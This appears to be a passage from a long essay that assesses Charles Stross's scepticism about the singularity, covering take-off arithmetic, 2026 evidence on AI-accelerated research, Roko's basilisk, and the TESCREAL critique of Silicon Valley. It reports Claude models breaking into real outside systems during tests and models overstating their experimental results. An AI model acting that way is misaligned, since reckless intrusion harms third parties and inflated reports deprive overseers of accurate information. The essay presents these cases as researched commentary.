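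Stross's third target was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that if advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, most people with experiences like ours are inside one. Stross answered that nobody in the simulation could test this, and he doubted that anyone so advanced would bother to simulate ancestors as primitive as us. The economist Robin Hanson objected in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity* that a lack of general interest doesn't settle the matter. Even if only one descendant in a million ever simulates an ancestor, the simulated people could outnumber the real ones, given enough descendants. Stross's point that nobody can test the argument is stronger, but the argument has little to do with whether a singularity is coming. He seems to have included it because people who believed one often believed the other.

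### How much did he claim?

Stross concluded that these ideas give people little help in building a good life. He didn't rule them out, but he thought it unwise to assume "that they're coming down the pipeline within my lifetime". Someone who gave a singularity a one-in-five chance could follow this advice about how to live. He went further in a comment that a reader quoted to Hanson, writing "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen". He was just tired of fans who demanded to know when they could upload their minds.

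Yet in the same essay, Stross flatly predicts that there will be no hard take-off, no slow take-off and no other "exponential outburst" driven by AI. This prediction does not follow from the guesses before it, and it has caused most of the difficulty his argument has faced since.

Hanson thought the essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". In his view, most thoughtful believers already agreed with much of it. They too expected designers to leave human failings out of AI and unmodified uploads to lose out eventually. People disagreed about when AI would arrive, how quickly it would improve, whether one project would pull ahead of the rest, and how fast the economy would then grow. Stross had said little about any of these questions.

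Hanson also doubted that there would be a sudden take-off, and published his doubts at the same time. *The Betterness Explosion*, a post on Overcoming Bias, compared "intelligence" to "betterness". He argued that nobody fears a scientist will discover a general theory of betterness and use it to become better at everything, because useful theories tend to improve a narrow range of abilities. He thought a grand theory of intelligence that let one machine take over the world was about as unlikely. Large language models have since improved at many different tasks together, which is evidence against his claim that broad improvement is so hard, but doesn't show that one machine could far surpass everyone else.

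Naam gave the question of speed some arithmetic. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 1.4 times as intelligent as itself (the square root of 2). The successor could manage an improvement of only 1.19 times, and each later step would be smaller again. Multiplied together, all the steps after the original machine come to

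2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2,

so the process stops at a doubling. If the difficulty grew only in proportion to intelligence, the gains would not shrink and there would be a take-off. Everything depends on the exponent, and Naam had no measurement of it for intelligence, only examples from fields such as chemistry.

He also pointed to Intel, which used better chips to design better chips for decades without a sudden leap. The performance of its chips doubled at roughly constant intervals. This is a good argument against a hard take-off, but steady doubling is still exponential growth, and Stross had ruled out an exponential outburst of any kind.

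### The forecasts in late 2026

No hard take-off has happened, but a slow one is harder to rule out. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, which is the feedback loop that Good and Vinge described, though people still do part of the work. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

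The models were much weaker at coming up with ideas. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. It is therefore still unclear whether Stross was right to forecast that there would be no slow take-off. The evidence against his forecast has grown, but he may yet be right if the gains shrink as Naam expected.

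Stross's prediction about everyday AI products has held up well. In 2011 he expected "increasingly solicitous machines" that would understand our language, respond to our needs and take hints, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". Today's chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), are close to that. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), he called the non-sentient AI of his novel *Rule 34* "a very near-miss at predicting our LLM-riddled present". He deserves some credit, because many people in 2011 pictured AI as a mind with plans of its own.

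Stross's reassurance about machines built to serve us has failed. He wrote that they would put us at risk of disaster only "if we harbour self-destructive impulses". In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. These incidents were not disasters and don't show a machine seeking power for its own ends, but they show that a machine built to serve us can do damage nobody involved wants, through human error and reckless pursuit of its task.

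His premise about demand has also held up poorly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that AI has already surpassed humanity, according to Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026). Altman has an interest in saying so, and his claim doesn't prove that it has. But a leading company now advertises the kind of ability that Stross thought buyers would not want. The ethical problems he expected to stop development have not done so far. As his critics said, developers could leave out the human failings and continue.

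Around the time of the essay, a reader emailed Stross to ask what milestone would make him expect human-level AI within five years. He suggested a good working simulation of a human neuron together with a functional model of the whole brain and nervous system. Alternatively, he wrote, if somebody showed him a household robot that could clean the toilet or sew a new hem on a pair of jeans, he would start stocking up on "canned goods and ammunition".

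Cleaning a toilet is hard for a robot because bowls differ in shape and colour, dirt and mineral stains need different treatment, and the robot has to move the magazines off the tank and put them back. Robots have become capable in more orderly places. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. But a production line is much more predictable than a stranger's bathroom, so this result doesn't meet Stross's test.

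Even if no robot ever meets Stross's standard, that would not vindicate him. He offered such a robot as a sign that human-level AI was close, and AI could reach that level without it. The sign may have been a poor choice, because machines have turned out to be better at writing software than at housework. Moravec had observed in *Mind Children* that some adult reasoning is easier for computers than the perception and movement of a small child. Stross recommended the book to others, but he chose a sign that depended on the skills machines were slower to acquire.

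In his emailed answers, Stross also explained why he feared AI less than "cheap, out-of-control gene hacking". He mentioned an Australian experiment in which researchers accidentally made a mousepox virus far more lethal. He thought asking about self-improving AI was like asking in 1901 whether a flapping aircraft would eventually lay eggs. Nobody has uploaded a mind, so his prediction of a holy war over uploading remains untested.

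### What Stross makes of it

Stross does not think the last few years have proved him wrong. In December 2025 he wrote in *Charlie's Diary* that today's language models "are not intelligent" and amount to "autocomplete on steroids". He said that a model given a question produces something shaped like an answer. He suggested that this especially impresses chief executives, whose job is largely to judge between plausible arguments, and that they then force the tools on their staff.

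As evidence that the tools don't help, he cited a study, also by METR, of software developers using tools from early 2025. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The study was fair evidence when he used it, but METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests that the tools do help. His theory about executives could explain why companies buy a useless product. It doesn't explain working code as well, because whether code runs doesn't depend on how plausible it seems.

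In October 2025 Stross called the AI boom a bubble and its data centres the equivalent of 2020's Bored Ape NFTs, digital pictures of apes that people once traded for large sums. To the "limited extent" that language models are useful, he expected people to run them on their own machines. He also thought that Moore's Law, the regular improvement in computer chips, was almost over. But a bubble can burst without making the technology useless, as happened with railways in the nineteenth century.

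Stross posted on Mastodon that "The singularity has been cancelled" and that we are getting "the spamularity" instead. In another thread, online by early 2026, he added that anyone who can "manufacture plausibility at scale" can get round centuries of accumulated scepticism. This is a serious worry, and would be even if the models were intelligent. He has also been building a new fictional universe with interstellar travel but no general AI, uploading or singularity.

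Stross still claims some foresight. When Hacker News readers marvelled in 2026 at how much of *Accelerando* seemed to be coming true, he replied as cstross that he had written its opening in 1998 and that the direction of things was already obvious then. He warned them not to call the book optimistic or "pro-AI", because by its end humanity is extinct and survives only in the memory of "something arguably not alive".

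## Roko's basilisk and the beliefs of Silicon Valley

People who call singularitarianism a religion often cite an episode from July 2010. A user of the forum LessWrong known as Roko suggested that a future AI might torture people who knew it was possible but did too little to help create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the forum, deleted the post and banned the subject. The argument became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it supposedly put people in danger.

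The story has a judge with godlike powers, a hell and a forbidden text, which would appeal to anyone who shares Stross's view. But it is evidence of what people on LessWrong believed only if they accepted the argument or behaved as if they did.

### A threat from an AI that does not exist

Ordinary blackmail works because the blackmailer is around to carry out the threat. Roko's AI does not exist yet, and nothing it does later can change what people do now. Roko tried to solve this problem with decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and particularly with a puzzle called the prisoner's dilemma.

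Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($15 rather than $10, or $1 rather than nothing), so causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, recommends it. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice. The only possible results are then $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating looks better. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless" decision theory that recommends cooperating when both players follow the theory and both know it.

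The players don't have to meet, or even live at the same time, as long as each can predict the other. Roko turned this kind of cooperation into blackmail. Suppose Alice is alive now and knows exactly how a future AI will reason. If the AI will punish people who did not help create it, she can work that out today without receiving a threat, and has a reason to help. The AI in turn can work out that people like Alice help only if it is the kind of AI that punishes.

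Roko imagined a benevolent AI of the kind Yudkowsky had suggested, which would pursue what humanity would want on fuller reflection. Such an AI could save many lives, so more people would die the longer it took to build, and it might decide that frightening people into hurrying was worth the cruelty. Roko thought it might punish those who knew about threats to human survival but didn't give all their spare income to reducing them. The AI could punish even the dead, by simulating them and torturing the simulations. People who had never heard the argument would be safe, since a threat cannot influence someone who doesn't know about it.

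### Why most readers rejected it

By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help, so torturing them would use up resources and gain it nothing. Roko could reply that an AI following a timeless decision theory might stick to its policy anyway, but it would use fewer resources by letting people believe the threat and never carrying it out. Nobody alive today can inspect its reasoning closely enough to tell a bluff from a commitment. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

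Alice can also adopt a policy of never giving in to blackmail, which would make threatening her pointless. Yudkowsky thought that a well-designed reasoner would refuse all such threats while still accepting deals that benefit both sides. Nobody had formally proved whether a reasoner following his theory would refuse or give in.

Readers outside LessWrong had simpler objections. In *Roko's Basilisk, or why we're all going to robot hell*, a thread on the Penny Arcade forums, one poster pointed out that a simulation made after your death may be somebody else, in which case the AI is threatening to hurt a stranger. Another doubted that an ordinary person's donations would make the AI arrive any sooner. A third observed that the basilisk is bad publicity for AI research, so a future AI might prefer to torture the people who spread the story.

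That last objection also applies to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because a believer may gain heaven and an unbeliever risks hell. Some other god might punish that belief. Stross wrote a long blog post about the basilisk. According to one participant in the thread, he reached much the same conclusion as an earlier commenter, who had said that the AI was no different from Pascal's God. The participant also asked why anyone would ascribe a human emotion like retribution to something we cannot understand. Others replied that Roko's AI tortures people because it has calculated that arriving sooner does more good than the torture does harm, not because it is angry.

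Yudkowsky gave Stross's opinion little weight as evidence. When a critic on LessWrong took some comfort from Stross's lack of alarm about AI, Yudkowsky dismissed this as "pluralistic ignorance", in which people stay calm because everyone around them looks calm.

### The ban

Within hours, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and wrote in capitals that people must not think about superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive for blackmail. He said he was banning the post because it could cause nightmares and might encourage distant superintelligences to carry out their threats, though he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking about them in such detail knew how. *Don't read this post* (Singler, 2016) quotes at length a separate notice, which said the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko had reported that one person at the Singularity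 Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, was having terrible nightmares.

In a fuller account on Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko because he was shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get people tortured, had promptly published it. Yudkowsky said he had never thought Roko's version was correct, but had feared that some variant might be. He saw no reason to leave the idea up, since readers gained nothing from seeing it.

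This is consistent with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010, but it makes the ban sound more ordinary than it was. Many moderators would remove a post that gave people nightmares, though very few would also worry about the motives of superintelligences that might exist one day. He rejected Roko's argument but took seriously the possibility that somebody could repair it.

The ban lasted for years and made the basilisk famous. Members could not explain on their own forum why they disagreed with the idea, so outsiders relied on RationalWiki, a website critical of the group. In 2014 *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

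### Was it religion?

Beth Singler, an anthropologist who has also written about religion in singularity fiction, examined the affair in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017), drawing on the deleted post, Yudkowsky's comments, Reddit threads and press coverage. She asked how people who set rationality against religion, and wrote dismissively of "Goddists", came to tell such a familiar religious story. She did not try to judge whether the argument was sound. She calls the affair an example of "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns in a setting that considers itself secular. Some members had noticed the likeness themselves, saying they had first heard about the basilisk as children in Sunday school.

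Roko's argument does resemble Pascal's, but Pascal wanted people to believe in God, whereas Roko wanted people not to build the AI, an option no one has with God. Singler's abstract for *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* also describes the AI as "sometimes known as the 'Singularity'", and discusses the singularity as a being with its own purposes. Roko's post used the word for an event, an explosion of intelligence. Using it as the name of a being makes the belief look more like belief in a god than it was.

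Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, answered the popular version of the charge in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. He wrote that other members promptly rejected the argument, and that critics who call it a fundraising device never cite anyone who used it to raise money. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. Bensinger thinks the critics made a mistake in logic, because "If we build this AI, it will torture people who didn't donate" can equally be a reason to donate or a reason not to build the AI.

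Bensinger was defending his own community, but others there gave similar estimates. The essayist Gwern wrote that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. Another user guessed that fewer than ten people who knew the argument believed it, while a larger number avoided it just in case, because of Yudkowsky's reaction. Both users were reporting their impressions. The larger group is more relevant to Stross's critique, because avoiding an idea one doesn't believe is not the same as joining a religion, but it does involve being influenced by something besides the evidence.

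Critics have a better argument that doesn't require anyone to believe in the basilisk. According to *Roko's basilisk*, RationalWiki's article on the affair, LessWrong disowns the conclusion but promotes most of the premises. Many members do think that a good enough copy of you would be you, and that a superintelligence might be able to make one. Christians reserve such power over the dead for God. But philosophers often accept several premises and reject a conclusion drawn from them, and here the members rejected the steps that make the threat work. The basilisk shows how much power they were willing to imagine a future machine having, but their other writing had already made that clear.

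Commentators still blur this distinction. The July 2026 post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* calls the basilisk a "belief" that is "even more unhinged than it sounds", and stresses that it comes from the website of Yudkowsky, an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of AI. Yudkowsky founded the website, but he rejected the argument and tried to suppress it.

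The community's wider conduct offers further support for Stross's critique. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* examines small groups that grew up around LessWrong and its rationalist movement, whose members try to reason better. Several interviewees said that the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, provide the raw material for a cult. The essays implicitly promise that anyone who learns the art of thinking can join a small elite that shapes humanity's future. This promise can attract people who want a saviour, and it is stronger evidence of a religious side to the movement than the basilisk is, because people organised their lives around it. The article also says that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in leading a cult and has kept his distance from efforts to build the community.

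### From the forum to the founders

The forum's ideas eventually reached much richer people. The basilisk reportedly helped bring together Elon Musk and the musician Grimes, who had put a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in a 2015 video. People can know about a thought experiment without believing it, but by then Stross had begun to worry less about odd beliefs on email lists than about their influence on people with money.

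In his December 2017 talk, Stross criticised science fiction for taking "narratives of progress at face value", according to the talk's description (quoted in Boing Boing, 2017). He went further in November 2023, when he opened a talk in Stuttgart called "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus" with "a heartfelt apology for my part in the silicon valley oligarchy's rise to power" (quoted in Werdmuller, 2023). The title comes from a 2021 joke by the writer Alex Blechman, in which an author invents the Torment Nexus as a warning and a technology company then proudly announces that it has built one from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*.

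The talk mainly criticized TESCREAL, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. Stross called these beliefs together a political ideology common among Silicon Valley billionaires of a certain age, and traced it to "an uncritical reading of the bad science fiction of decades past" (quoted in *…ever wonder why the 21st century*).

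He also attacked the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the British prime minister had recently interviewed Musk on stage. In a passage reproduced in *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), he complained that governments were taking their agenda from stories by "popular entertainers like me". He said very rich people were using "shadow puppets" from half-remembered fiction to manipulate investors into giving them more money.

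This is a different charge from the one he made in 2011. Calling an idea a religion implies that its followers believe it, but someone can use a story to manipulate investors without believing it. Some founders may be sincere, others cynical, and a few both, but Stross would need different evidence for each. Spending one's own money on a hopeless project suggests faith, while raising other people's money with a frightening or glorious story is consistent with either sincerity or cynicism.

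### Did the novels cause it?

Stross makes the causal claim most clearly in *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, the short version he published in Scientific American that December. He begins with Hugo Gernsback, who launched the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926 and filled it with stories of capitalist success, technical fixes and the conquest of frontiers. John W. Campbell, who edited a rival magazine from 1937 to 1971, added racism and hostility to the left. Later writers recycled these assumptions to please readers who had learned to expect them, much as a language model trained on earlier models' output repeats their faults. Future billionaires read this fiction as teenagers, and now have more than half a trillion dollars between them to spend on making it real. Stross calls TESCREAL "essentially a theological program" that makes its high priests rich.

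There is good evidence that founders like science fiction and borrow from it. Mark Zuckerberg spent $10 billion on a "Metaverse", a word from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. Peter Thiel named a company after an object in *The Lord of the Rings* and has said he would like to be immortal like Tolkien's elves. In January 2026 Musk told Pentagon leaders, "We want to make Star Trek real", according to Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026). He was asking for support at the time, so the remark may reflect salesmanship as much as his motives.

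It is much harder to show that the founders would have wanted different things if they had read different books. The writer Noah Smith addressed this in his reply to Stross, *In defense of science fiction*, where he accepted that readers can mistake a warning for an invitation. After Michael Lewis described the excesses of bond trading in *Liar's Poker*, many fans asked him how to become bond traders. But Smith found hardly any such mistakes on Stross's list. Novelists usually present space settlement and longer lives as good things, so a billionaire who pursues them has not misread the books. Stross's best example is *Snow Crash*, which is set in a grim America, though Smith notes that fiction often treats virtual worlds favourably.

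Smith also noticed that Stross makes two nearly opposite complaints. One is that billionaires misread warnings as plans (in the talk, they "mistook a dystopia for a road map"; quoted in Willison, 2023), and the other is that they correctly absorbed the right-wing values of Gernsback and Campbell. Both could be true of different books, but Stross does not say which founder learned what from which book.

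Smith suspects that people mostly choose fiction that suits values they already have. Stross's example of Musk supports Smith's view. Musk lands rockets on barges that he named after spaceships in Iain M. Banks's novels, which are set in a socialist utopia, and Stross remarks on the irony. If readers absorbed the politics of science fiction, Musk should have picked up some of Banks's socialism, but he seems to have been drawn only to the spaceships. The historian Jill Lepore likewise says, in Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, that technology leaders miss important parts of their favourite stories.

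It is easier to defend the weaker claim that science fiction makes Silicon Valley's ambitions look noble without having caused them. Wang and Farrell (2026), in *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?*, write that Silicon Valley "likes to dress its ambitions" in the science fiction of the 1950s. Stross often makes the same point, as when he writes that cosmism gives billionaires "an appealing justification for self-enrichment". Such a justification can still do harm by winning over employees, investors and governments. The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told Nautilus that science fiction is useful for brainstorming but poor at product development, because writers want drama and the public has to live with the mistakes.

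### Other replies

A commenter on LessWrong objected that Stross has the history partly backwards. Freeman Dyson and Hans Moravec were scientists and engineers thinking about what might be physically possible, and novelists then borrowed from them. Stross himself took the matrioshka brain in *Accelerando* from Robert Bradbury's design. Ideas travelled in both directions, so finding one in an old novel doesn't show that it started there or that nobody has checked it since.

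TESCREAL also covers people who disagree about nearly everything practical. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Stross's article criticises for wanting an unregulated technological future, has called fears about AI "lunacy", while Yudkowsky thinks that building superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a participant tells Metz, a reporter who had written about AI as a "techno-religion", that the description fits Kurzweil much better than Yudkowsky. Stross calls the seven beliefs "separate but overlapping". He describes effective altruists as neglecting present suffering for the sake of a better world centuries away. This is true of some of them, but the movement's best-known pledge, to give at least a tenth of one's income, promises to help others "now and in the years to come".

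LessWrong's 2016 survey offers a partial check on Stross's remark to AFP that TESCREAL is what former Christians get when they reinvent religion. About 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only 30% came from families without any, so many members had probably left a religion, as he supposes. The survey doesn't show how many had been Christian, and a high proportion of other young American atheists must also have come from religious families without ending up on LessWrong. Stross has also cited the physicist Frank Tipler, writing on social media that Tipler's book *The Physics of Immortality* sets out to prove these ideas and "takes a left turn into evangelical Christianity". Tipler is a striking example, but only one, and he made the Christian part explicit.

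The LessWrong commenter thought that Stross's position was largely political. Progressives and libertarians quarrel within science fiction, and many progressives who don't care about the genre also resist the idea that AI could be catastrophic. Stross's talk gives this reading some support, because he moves quickly from AI to rotting infrastructure, private equity and hateful social networks, which are reasons to dislike billionaires whether or not AI is dangerous. But a political motive doesn't prove Stross wrong, just as a religious motive doesn't prove a singularitarian wrong. His complaint that a few rich men have too much influence over public policy stands even if their fears about AI are correct, and it may matter more in that case.

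The commenter also imagined a world with slightly different physics, in which a scientist around 1900 foresees nuclear bombs and calculates that using one would set fire to the atmosphere. The people trying to build the bomb laugh at the warning, and others laugh because the idea sounds preposterous. Stross could truthfully tell the scientist that the rich men funding the bomb got the idea for it from a novel, but somebody would still have to check the calculation.
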